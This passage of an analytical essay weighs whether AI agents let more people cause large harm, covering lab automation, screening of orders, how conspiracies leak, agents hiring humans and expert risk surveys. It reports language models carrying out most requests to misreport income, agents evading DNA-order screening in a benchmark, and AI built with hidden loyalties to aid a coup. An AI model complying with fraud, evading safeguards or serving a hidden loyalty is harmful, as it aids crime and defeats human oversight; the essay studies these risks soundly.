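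That division of labour is typical. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of the field, describes a chemistry system called ChemAgents that physically carried out six multistep tasks and then a seventh in a new laboratory. According to the review, this shows that the system can perform tasks people prescribe for it, but it doesn't independently confirm the products or show that the same abilities carry over from one laboratory to another. Some other well-known "AI scientists" don't run experiments. Co-Scientist, for example, proposed drug treatments for a type of leukaemia, and experts decided which to test on cells.

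Biology seems to be further behind. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes agents that write procedures, turn them into code for laboratory devices and revise them after seeing results. Its own benchmark showed a gap between what existing agents can do and what fully autonomous laboratory work would require. *BioAgent* (2026) describes a system that learns and reuses skills for long laboratory procedures, but leaves tests on a broader range of procedures to future work. By late 2026, a specialist could hand a good deal of routine work to machines that other specialists had set up. A novice would first need access to such a laboratory, or the skill to build one.

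The need for access is also the main reply to the worry about automation. Companies that make DNA or run experiments for customers can check who is ordering and what they want, and refuse, and so can shared automated laboratories. A novice who buys services instead of learning skills therefore creates more occasions for someone to notice. If a harmful project needed four outside services and each had an even chance of spotting it, the project would get past all of them about 6% of the time, because the chances multiply as they do across the steps of a long task. This assumes that the checks are independent, and they may not be, because an order that looks innocent to one company may look innocent to the next.

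Screening also has to work without driving away honest customers. If one customer in a million is malicious and a check wrongly flags one honest customer in a thousand, staff will face about a thousand false alarms for every malicious customer. They can clear most of these by asking for more information, but that takes time, and a company that skips this step can charge less.

AI may also weaken some of the checks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents outperformed the median human expert on a benchmark that included evading the screening of DNA orders. The test was done on a computer, so it doesn't show that a real order would arrive, but it is a good reason not to rely on checking sequences alone. Verifying the customer's identity and institution uses information that the design of the order doesn't affect. The review favours several layers of safeguards for reasons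 like this.

Screening has the least effect on equipment that a person owns. *BioAgent* cites a robot kit that laboratories can reproduce and control with coding agents. If such kits became cheap and reliable enough for a beginner, the owner could repeat steps in private without asking a company to perform them. The owner would still need materials, which suppliers could refuse to provide. For now, a beginner would also need the practical skill to set up, adjust and repair the robot.

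## What changes when a plan no longer needs accomplices

The people who take part in a harmful project can stop it, as can suppliers and laboratories that refuse an order. Some of the people an organiser asks for help will refuse, and others will join and then talk at home, quarrel over money or go to the police. An organiser who gives a helper's work to an agent saves the wages and also avoids involving someone who might have ended the plan.

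Suppose the manager of the five clinics decides to bill insurers for blood tests that never took place. Doing this by hand might take twenty people, including receptionists, technicians and billing clerks, and any of them could expose the fraud.

### The chance that someone informs

If each of *n* helpers informs with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does is

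1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

With *r* at 5%, twenty helpers give a 64% chance that someone informs, and two give about 10%.

| Helpers | Each informs with probability 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |

The formula assumes that every helper knows enough to inform, that all are equally likely to inform, that they decide independently, and that one informant is enough to end the plan. Organisers work hard to make the first and third assumptions false. If only four of the manager's twenty helpers know that the tests are fake, the risk drops from 64% to 19%. Recruiting from one family or sect also helps, because its members tend to be loyal or disloyal together. Suppose that half of such groups contain nobody who would inform, and that in the other half each member has a 10% chance of informing. The average is still 5%, but the risk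 with twenty helpers is 44% instead of 64%. A tip also does not always end a plan, as when Aum Shinrikyo survived its neighbours' complaints.

The formula can also understate the risk. Helpers give plans away by accident, and people who refuse to join still know about the fraud. If half refuse, the manager has to ask forty people to get twenty helpers. If each of the forty has a 5% chance of exposing the fraud, the overall risk of exposure is 87%.

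### What exposed conspiracies suggest

The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. The best-known attempt is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which set out to show that thousands of people could not have kept a faked moon landing secret. The model adds time to the formula:

*L* = 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

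*L* is the chance that a conspiracy of *N* people leaks within *t* years, and *p* is each person's chance of leaking it in a given year, on purpose or by mistake. *φ* has the same formula as above, but the model uses it as a yearly leak rate.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance (up to 30,000 people, six years); the Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated (6,700 people, 25 years); and faulty forensic work at the FBI (500 people, six years). The estimates range from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. At the lowest rate, a secret can involve at most 1,257 people if its chance of leaking within ten years is to stay at or below 5%.

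At these rates, a twenty-person plot looks almost perfectly safe, with between a 0.008% and a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, far below 64%. But Grimes chose numbers that favour the conspirators, counting nearly everyone who worked at each institution. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that most of those people were in no position to know. For the forensic scandal, Grimes counted 500 people, but only 28 FBI examiners did the hair analysis at its centre. Using 28 instead raises *p* to 0.44% a year, which gives the twenty-person plot about an 8% chance of leaking in its first year.

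Hagen also objects that all three secrets came out, so the sample leaves out every conspiracy that stayed hidden, which probably makes *p* too high. Exposure is also different from failure, Hagen argues, because many plans need secrecy only until they have worked. This limits what we can learn from Grimes's model about an attack that takes six weeks to prepare. And in all three cases, colleagues who came across the secret at work exposed it. As the philosopher M Dentith had pointed out, none of them were conspirators. Any honest nurse who sees the billing records could expose the manager's fraud in the same way, but twenty agents on a laptop have no colleagues who could come across the plan.

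The model also contained a mathematical error in how it handled groups whose size changes over time. A reader, nmrqip, pointed this out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016). Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equation, and the results for groups of constant size, including those above, did not change.

Grimes attributes lasting secrecy to how few people knew, rather than to unusual discretion among them. This explanation seems right, and it doesn't depend on the disputed estimates, because fewer helpers mean less risk whatever the value of *r*.

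### Twenty people or twenty agents

If the manager runs the same fraud with twenty AI agents, the agents write the false test records, submit the claims and answer the insurers' questions.

| Check on the plan | Twenty people | Twenty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Each person decides separately, and those who refuse still know | The model may refuse, but the manager can try a different one |
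| Informing | Anyone may report the fraud out of conscience, fear or hope of a reward | The agents normally report only to the manager, though the company running the model may notice |
| Loose talk | Helpers tell partners and friends | None, but the software may keep every instruction |
| Quarrels | Helpers argue over shares, and one may threaten to tell | None |
| Doubts | A clerk says that no clinic does this many tests | An agent may say the same, and the manager can tell it to carry on |
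| Payment | Twenty people want money that the accounts must hide | One bill from an AI company |
| Outsiders | Patients, insurers and auditors may notice | The same people may notice |

Most of the checks that disappear depend on a person's conscience or self-interest. A written record replaces them, and in many cases a company can read it. The last row hardly changes. Suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering the fraud, and each human helper independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The manager's total risk is then 75% with twenty helpers and still 30% with none.

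AI agents' refusals are also less independent than people's. If each person independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the first twenty people the manager asks will all agree about 1% of the time. If the manager instead uses twenty copies of one model and the first accepts the job, the other nineteen probably will too.

### How often people and machines agree to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them, and whether machines are more likely than human helpers to comply when asked to cheat.

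In the first two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, people saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. How they instructed the program made an enormous difference:

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
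|---|---|
| Personally | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" can't avoid seeing that it is a lie, but turning a dial toward profit lets a person cheat without ever stating the lie. (The measure of cheating is strict, since even one notch away from full accuracy counted as partial cheating.) Giving an agent a broad goal is more like turning the dial. The clinic manager could tell an agent to increase income from testing without ever asking how it would do so.

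In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human helper and for a language model. There was no clear sign that they asked the model to cheat more. Another 975 people then acted as the helpers and earned more if they followed the instructions. The fourth study used the same design, but participants had to declare income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more, telling them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human helpers.

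The larger difference was in how often the helpers complied. Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 60% to 95%. Suppose a plan needs five helpers in a row to comply, and they decide independently. All five will comply in 1% of cases if they are people who each comply 40% of the time, and in 77% if they are machines that each comply 95% of the time. The machine figure will be higher if they are copies of one model.

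Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. In the die task, GPT-4 was the only model that usually stopped cheating when given a general reminder about honesty. In the tax task, the same reminder made every model except Llama mostly honest, provided it came at the end of the user's message. An explicit ban on the specific kind of misreporting in each task, also placed at the end of the user's message, worked best in both. A company can't easily write such a ban in advance for every way of cheating.

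The experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are all now old, and newer models may refuse more. The stakes were also only a few cents. Just as a person who would misreport a die roll for a stranger might still call the police about a plan to hurt someone, a model that reports a false six may well refuse to help with violence. The experiments are therefore good evidence about petty dishonesty, and perhaps about the billing fraud, but not about how often models would comply with worse requests.

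### Seizing power without supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most ambitious version of the argument about accomplices. Nobody has been able to seize a country alone, because a leader needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and enough refusals can defeat the attempt. The paper argues that once AI systems can do this work, a very small group or even one person could stage a coup, including in an established democracy.

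They describe three ways this could happen. Heads of government or military commanders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. People who build AI could give it a hidden loyalty that would remain after armies and ministries adopted it. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and attack computer networks better than anyone else. All three depend on AI considerably more capable than today's, and the first two also require governments to give it real power.

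A non-expert with no official position and few resources can also do computer work without the willing people it used to require. This may matter even more to an unknown individual than to a general, because hardly anyone would have followed the individual.

The rest doesn't apply to a member of the public. A general who replaces 1,000 soldiers with obedient machines already commands the weapons and the bases, so the soldiers' possible refusal was one of the last obstacles. Someone who starts 1,000 agents at home gets 1,000 workers but no weapons and no authority that others are used to obeying. That person also lacks exclusive access to the agents, since the police and the intended victims can use the same ones. Only people who can tamper with a model that others will rely on can give it hidden loyalties.

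### Hiring people who don't know the plan

AI agents can pay people to do physical tasks that the agents can't do themselves, such as carrying a parcel. A website called RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let them do this. One advertisement was for someone to meet a man named David at the door of a Barcelona club at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on February 20. At least 99 were posted through software connections rather than the web page, though a person may have been behind some of them. The median price was $25 per worker. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the tasks, including all 99 posted through software, so workers had no reliable way to tell who or what was hiring them. They also saw only the task, not its purpose.

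Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the tasks (17%) as suspicious, with one false alarm. The problems included fraud and impersonation. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that classed about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com as abusive, so the 17% rate is no worse than on some marketplaces where people do the hiring.

It isn't clear how much work anyone did. Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who got no response from any agent when he offered to work for $5 an hour. When he hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers, an agent sent him ten messages in a day. In early 2026, having agents hire people was a poor way to get work done, and even a worker who badly wanted an assignment could have misgivings.

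Splitting a harmful plan into innocent-looking tasks is attractive because a person who sees only one task has little to report. Suppose this cuts each worker's chance of informing from 5% to 0.5%. The chance that at least one of twenty such workers informs is then 9.5%, about the same as with two accomplices who know everything. But the workers can still describe their tasks to investigators afterwards, and somebody had to pay them. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) points out that banks must identify their customers and can stop payments. Cryptocurrency weakens this check, though the exchanges that turn it into ordinary money can still apply it.

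### Who is responsible

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system recognises the agent doing the hiring as a person, and that contract and labour law weren't written with such an employer in mind. Criminal law is better prepared than this suggests. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) draws mainly on English law, which has long dealt with people who commit crimes through someone unaware of the plan. In one old case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, whom the law calls an "innocent agent". By the same reasoning, a worker who unknowingly helps with a crime is usually not guilty, and the person who set it up is. A worker who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking may also be guilty.

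Krook considers five scenarios, including an agent that turns to crime without being told to, a user nobody can identify and a chain of agents that hire other agents. Each has four parties who might be liable: the user, the agent, its developer and the hired worker. Krook finds the party clearly liable in one of the twenty outcomes and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected.

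For deliberate misuse, the gap is smaller than the count suggests, because five of the nine involve the agent itself, which nobody expects a court to jail. The one clear case is the one that matters here, a user who orders a crime on purpose. The law already covers the dishonest clinic manager, whether the helpers are clerks or programs. Finding that person is harder, and Krook notes that the hired workers may be the only people investigators can identify.

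One of Krook's proposals is a duty for workers to take reasonable care when an agent hires them, for example by looking into a request to accept a huge transfer of money. This would raise *r* in the formula again by giving people a reason to ask what a task is for. It would also put a legal burden on people doing odd jobs for $25.

### AI companies as witnesses

One could reply that the company running the model replaces the accomplices as a check, since it can keep logs, train the model to refuse, and close accounts. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, and Krook cites a ruling in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against Microsoft as precedent for courts ordering the preservation of chat logs. A log records the exact words and time of an instruction that a clerk could forget or lie about.

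AI companies can sometimes detect these operations. Anthropic discovered both the 2025 extortion campaign and the spying campaign because the attackers were using its model. But the novice who broke into 14 companies was identified through his own logs, not by an AI company. He was also running stolen copies of Claude, so the accounts behind them belonged to the victims of the theft.

An AI company also knows less about the plan than an accomplice does. A billing clerk in the fraud knows that the patients never came in for tests. The AI company sees only a request to fill in test records, which thousands of honest clinics also make. In most cases there is only one such company. To be as strong a check as twenty helpers who each have a 5% chance of reporting the plan, it would have to notice and report the plan 64% of the time. Much of its value as a check comes afterwards, when investigators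 ask for the logs. The risk of being caught that way may deter the clinic manager, who hopes to keep both the money and the job, but it won't deter someone who expects to die in an attack.

None of this applies to an open-weight model on the director's own machine. Krook's unidentifiable user may need no account, so no company has a name or log to hand over or an account to close, and the director can delete whatever the software records. The model may still refuse some requests, but nobody else learns of the refusal, and the director can alter or replace the model. Open-weight models are less capable than the best ones, and the director has to buy or rent a powerful computer to run one. A company that rents out the computer would normally see the payment and how heavily the machine is used, but has little reason to read the conversation.

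Running the model at home does not remove the other witnesses, who are outside the computer. Insurers would still receive the clinic manager's false claims under the clinics' own name, and patients could still find tests they never had on their statements.

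## The argument that more people become able to cause large harm

If agents can replace some of the hours, skill and helpers that a harmful project needs, more people may be able to carry one out. Many people who worry about AI conclude that large harm, meaning mass casualties or the failure of services a society depends on, becomes more likely as a result. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Agents reduce the cost of some projects that could do large harm.
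2. Cost and lack of skill are what now keep people from attempting those projects.
3. Some of the people who become able to attempt them will do so.
4. The projects that become affordable include ones that reach a large scale.
5. Better defences and limits on access don't cancel the effect.

All five have to hold for the same kind of project. Agents have clearly made it cheaper to break into poorly defended companies, but there is only weak evidence that AI helps novices in a laboratory. An epidemic could kill millions of people, whereas the recorded break-ins have not come close to causing large harm. Someone who cites computer crime to show that agents cut costs, and disease to show how bad the results could be, has not yet identified a single project for which both are true.

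### Three versions of the argument

An early and influential version of this argument appeared in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. Attacks normally take human labour, intelligence and expertise. If AI systems supply these cheaply, more people should be able to carry out attacks, and to do so more often, and more targets should be worth attacking. The campaign against 1,200 websites in October 2026 fits the predictions about frequency and targets well, but it can't confirm that more people are able to attack, because the hacker's skill level is unknown.

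In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed, because any large population includes a few people who would use such a weapon out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". In the thought experiment, these people have the means to do so, but they are no more numerous or violent than in real history.

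Bostrom's argument covers technology in general, and he leaves open whether any technology this dangerous remains to be discovered. He also counts an event as devastation only if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, which may rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague is probably a disciplined biologist with a good career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lack the skill and patience. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the biologist's ability.

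Suppose, using invented numbers, that one adult in 100,000 can carry out a certain attack and one in 100,000 wants to. If ability and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both, among five billion adults, is 0.5. If able people are ten times less likely than others to have the motive, it is 0.05. Now suppose that agents make the attack possible for one adult in 100, and that the newly able are as likely as anyone else to have the motive. The expected number rises from 0.05 to about 500, a 10,000-fold increase. A factor of 1,000 comes from the larger number of able people, and a factor of ten comes from losing the link between ability and restraint. The argument can therefore hold even if Amodei is wrong about the link.

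Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is some evidence against Amodei's claim that capable people seldom want to carry out attacks. Amodei replies that we should expect this if attacks are difficult, because those who succeed must be capable, even if capable people seldom want to attack. Crimes that take little ability, such as school shootings, attract a different group. Amodei's explanation is reasonable, but it means that we can't learn much from data on successful attackers about how many less capable people would like to carry out attacks.

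### Why attackers use simple methods

Most violent attackers don't attempt anything complicated. Kempkey and colleagues cite Europol figures for 2024 that list 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, eight stabbings and six shootings. Agents could change these numbers if attackers choose simple methods because they lack skill, but may make little difference if attackers have other reasons.

There is historical evidence for both views. A wave of terrorism followed the invention of dynamite, which suggests some people had been waiting for an easier method. But bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades, and Kempkey and colleagues point out that no surge in sophisticated attacks followed. One likely explanation is that dynamite was a finished product, whereas the reader of a manual still had to do all the work. An agent is more like dynamite for computer crime, because it carries out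 the attack itself, but for physical projects it is closer to a better manual that can answer questions and help when something goes wrong.

Plots often fail for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. In 2015 a French extremist, Grégoire Moutaux, went to Ukraine to buy weapons and explosives, and was planning 15 attacks around the following year's European football championship. He offered money to a Ukrainian serviceman, who told the security service. Officers let the purchase go ahead under their control and arrested Moutaux at the Polish border. An AI agent could have given him plenty of advice, but he would still have needed someone to sell him the weapons.

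Other attackers could do more harm but don't want to. Groups that rely on local people for recruits, money and legitimacy risk losing all three if they kill indiscriminately. Simple methods are also more reliable. If a simple attack works four times in five and a complicated one works once in 1,000, the complicated one would need to do 800 times as much damage to be worth choosing, even for an attacker who cares only about total damage. An agent that raised the complicated attack's success rate to one in 100 would reduce that figure to 80. Agents could therefore change which attacks some people choose without increasing the number of people able to cause large harm.

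Violent people also seem to copy one another's methods. Amodei notes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the change. This is reassuring as long as nobody has set an example with a more destructive method. After the first success, others could copy that method, and Bostrom expects that they would.

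Even highly skilled attackers have seldom caused large harm. Amodei's examples include Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. Their skills probably helped them avoid capture, but Kaczynski killed three people and the letters killed five.

The premise that cost and lack of skill hold people back therefore seems true of many computer criminals and of a small number of violent people with very large ambitions. It is probably false for most people who commit violent attacks. This makes the number of potential new attackers much smaller than the number of people who want to hurt others, but not zero.

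### Would the newly able try?

Some of them may already have done so in computer crime. The novice in Addis Ababa is a possible example, though he might have tried something similar without agents.

Most evidence on violence comes from chat-based use of AI. Kempkey and colleagues list several attacks in 2025 whose perpetrators used AI in planning, including the truck attack in New Orleans, the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs. The New Orleans attack was by far the deadliest, killing 14 people, and its main weapon was a truck driven into a crowd. Kempkey and colleagues found little sign that AI made such attacks more effective. They also cite a September 2025 review by David Wells, which found no public case of generative AI giving terrorists an ability they couldn't easily have got elsewhere.

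The growing number of plots that involve AI does not by itself show that AI has created new attackers. If 40% of adults use chatbots, we would expect about 40% of plotters to use them too, even if chatbots had no effect on whether anyone attacked. To show that AI created new attackers, researchers would need to find people who had the motive, had given up for lack of skill, and then went ahead because of AI. The public cases don't show this, but they do show that violent people will use AI when it is available, so it would be unwise to assume that they will ignore better tools.

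Ability and extreme views together don't reliably lead to an attack. According to a study by Thomas Hegghammer that Kempkey and colleagues cite, at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to take part in a plot at home. These fighters had already risked their lives for a cause and had often received training. But plots that involved returning fighters were more likely to kill someone, so ability did matter once a person had decided to attack.

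Amodei thinks the best objection to the essay's argument is the gap between what AI makes possible and what violent people actually do. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't resemble the military fantasies that many killers have. It could also take months of careful work, even with an AI's help, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. Agents that do the work themselves reduce the need for patience, but the other obstacles concern what attackers want.

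Amodei replies in the essay that this is flimsy protection, because some terrorists are patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and a rare motive "only has to materialize once". He would still bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, and expects the danger to build up over several years and millions of people. This seems a fair response on motive, but one determined person is enough only if they have a realistic chance of success, and the essay's case for that depends on how much AI helps in practice. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from models of the same period, although its uncertainty range included a doubling.

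Amodei's most specific claim also concerns a narrower group than "everyone". He writes that, without safeguards, models were probably getting close to being useful to someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology. Millions of people fit that description, but they already have part of the training, and many have the kind of career that Amodei expects to discourage violence. The people who gain the ability to cause large harm may therefore keep some of the restraint they are assumed to lack.

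### Many small harms or one large one

Bostrom describes two ways for a technology to become too dangerous. It can make moderate harm extremely easy to cause, so that a great many people cause it, or it can make extreme harm moderately easy to cause, so that one group is enough. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could instead make a disease that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

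Computer crime with agents is closer to the first kind, but each successful attack does far less harm than a bomb. The 2017 WannaCry attack cost the UK's National Health Service £92 million, according to *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025). Roughly 800 losses of that size would add up to $100 billion, one common threshold for a catastrophe.

However, small harms can sometimes make each other worse. Bales argues that AI could cause several kinds of harm at once, including cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and that together they could do much more damage than they would separately. Bales aims only to show that this is plausible enough to investigate, and sets aside ways AI might help.

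Hospitals offer an example of how small harms can interact. Suppose a region can cope when up to three hospitals lose their computers at the same time, because the others take their patients. Attacks happen at random, and each puts a hospital out of action for a week. With 50 attacks a year, four or more hospitals are down at once for about six days of the year. With 100 attacks, it is about 47 days. Doubling the number of attacks, without making any of them worse, makes the total time the region can't cope nearly eight times as long.

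The most realistic way for cheap computer attacks to cause large harm is probably through many attacks on services that depend on one another, with repairs taking longer than the attacks. Thieves who avoid difficult targets and want to be paid have little reason to cause this on purpose, though they might do so by accident.

A biological attack could more easily cause a single large harm, because a disease can spread without further work by the attacker. Amodei worries most about biology for this reason, and considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill people. But novices have gained less from AI in biology, in practice, than in any other field. The strongest version of the argument therefore depends on agents, or the machines they control, becoming much more helpful with laboratory work.

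### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out a certain large attack and 1% of them are able to attempt it. Each able person tries once, and each attempt succeeds once in 1,000. All of these figures are illustrative. If *N* people have the intent, a share *a* of them are able, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*aN*)

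With ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If agents raise the share of people who are able to 20%, there are 200 attempts and the chance rises to about 18%. That assumes the 190 newcomers succeed as often as the original ten, which is unlikely. If they succeed a tenth as often, the chance is about 3%.

| What changes | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
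| Nothing | 10 | 1.0% |
| 190 more people are able, and all are as good as the first ten | 200 | 18% |
| 190 more are able, but they succeed a tenth as often | 200 | 2.9% |
| 190 more are able and as good, but only one in ten of them tries | 29 | 2.9% |
| 190 more are able, one in ten tries, and those succeed a tenth as often | 29 | 1.2% |
| Nobody new is able, but the first ten succeed ten times as often | 10 | 9.6% |

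In the last row, making ten experts ten times as effective adds more danger than 190 weak novices do. If an agent helps both groups, most of the added danger could therefore come from people who were already capable, although debates about AI and large harm often focus on novices.

A low success rate among novices isn't necessarily reassuring, because the danger from attackers can grow even as their average success rate falls. In the third row, about one attempt in 6,900 succeeds, compared with one in 1,000 before, but the chance of a successful attack nearly triples.

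If the figures are annual and stay constant, the chance of at least one success rises over five years to 5% in the first row, 63% in the second and 13% in the third.

The example treats attempts as independent and leaves out any response by the police, who would probably notice if attempts rose from 10 to 200. It also assumes the same attack throughout, so it can't show whether agents would make a successful attack more harmful.

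### The view of AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known critics of arguments like this. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology that society will absorb over decades, as it did earlier ones. They expect the more serious problems to come from people and organisations using AI for their own interests, which could increase inequality, weaken the press or concentrate power.

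They also reject using probabilities for catastrophic AI risks. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophes have no comparable history and no precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement and often disagree by orders of magnitude.

This criticism applies to the worked example. With 200 equally good attempts, the chance of at least one success is 18% if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, but 0.2% if the rate is one in 100,000 and 87% if it is one in 100. Nobody knows which of these rates is closest for any real attack. The comparison between rows is more reliable. As long as success remains rare, twenty times as many equally good attempts make at least one success about twenty times as likely, whatever the starting rate. The example can therefore help show what the argument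 depends on, but it can't be used to estimate the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful, so the main defences against misuse should be elsewhere, such as in email filters and checks on the purchase of biological materials. They therefore disagree with Amodei partly about whether defence can keep up, which the next section covers.

Critics of the essay have pointed out that attackers can start using a new AI system immediately, while a hospital may need years to approve one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say that their argument about slow adoption applies to the labour market, and that misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies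 to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They also recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines when the internet was young. They therefore largely agree that new tools can enable more people to commit computer crime.

They are more doubtful about biology, where an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge. So far, the trials with novices support them. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that they may be closer to right about the labour market in 2035 but treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. The two sides mostly agree about which steps are difficult today, and the main question is how long they will stay difficult.

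The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection to Bostrom in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. People often say that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage with guns, germs or computers, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed this trend. He argued that if the trend were strong and long-standing, it should be possible to find such data.

That is a good reason to doubt sweeping claims about history, but it is weaker evidence about rare disasters. In the worked example, when the share of people able to cause large harm rises twentyfold, the chance of a period with no successful attack falls only from 99% to 82%. Such a period would therefore be weak evidence that nothing had changed. The number of attempts would be much better evidence, because a rise from 10 to 200 would be hard to miss if investigators discovered even a fraction of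 them.

### What 272 experts estimated

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before most of the agent-assisted intrusions described earlier.

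One risk category covered the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2030 at 21% on average (95% confidence interval 15% to 27.5%) if governments and companies carried on as they were, and at 12% with practical and cost-effective precautions. This category was among the three most worrying risks for 26.8% of the experts, a higher share than for any other risk.

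These figures include governments that build autonomous weapons as well as lone attackers, and the survey didn't separate them. That makes the figures easy to misread as estimates of what newly able individuals will do. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A wave of computer crime could therefore count if it caused losses that large, even if it killed nobody.

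The experts may also have been more worried than most. Some volunteered for the study, and each estimated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people estimated each risk. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme events than people with good forecasting records do. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for much larger disasters, such as the death of 800 million people, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

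Another reason for caution is that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, these estimates would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years. The researchers did not estimate this combined chance, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take weapons and cyber misuse very seriously, but it doesn't show whether they are right, or whether they were thinking of novices, professionals or states.

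### More attempts, more capable attempts and a higher ceiling

People who say that AI "increases the risk" can mean that more attacks will happen, that more of them will succeed, or that the worst attacks will be worse. Kempkey and colleagues keep these apart with a standard formula:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They then judge how AI-assisted planning is likely to affect each part, using the British intelligence community's probability scale. On that scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, a "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, and "likely or probable" 55% to 75%.

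| Possible change | In the near term | As agents improve |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Realistic possibility | Likely or probable |
| A higher success rate | Realistic possibility | Likely or probable |
| More severe attacks | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |

These judgements concern only whether each quantity will rise, so a "likely" increase could still be tiny. Because they are about catastrophic terrorism, they don't contradict the much clearer evidence that agents already help with computer theft.

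AI agents will lead to more attempts only if cost or lack of skill was holding people back and some of those people go ahead. The apparent novice who attacked the FortiGate devices may be an example. Agents can also make existing attackers more capable. The professional who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025, for instance, was already a criminal. Evidence that novices gain little therefore isn't evidence that experts gain little.

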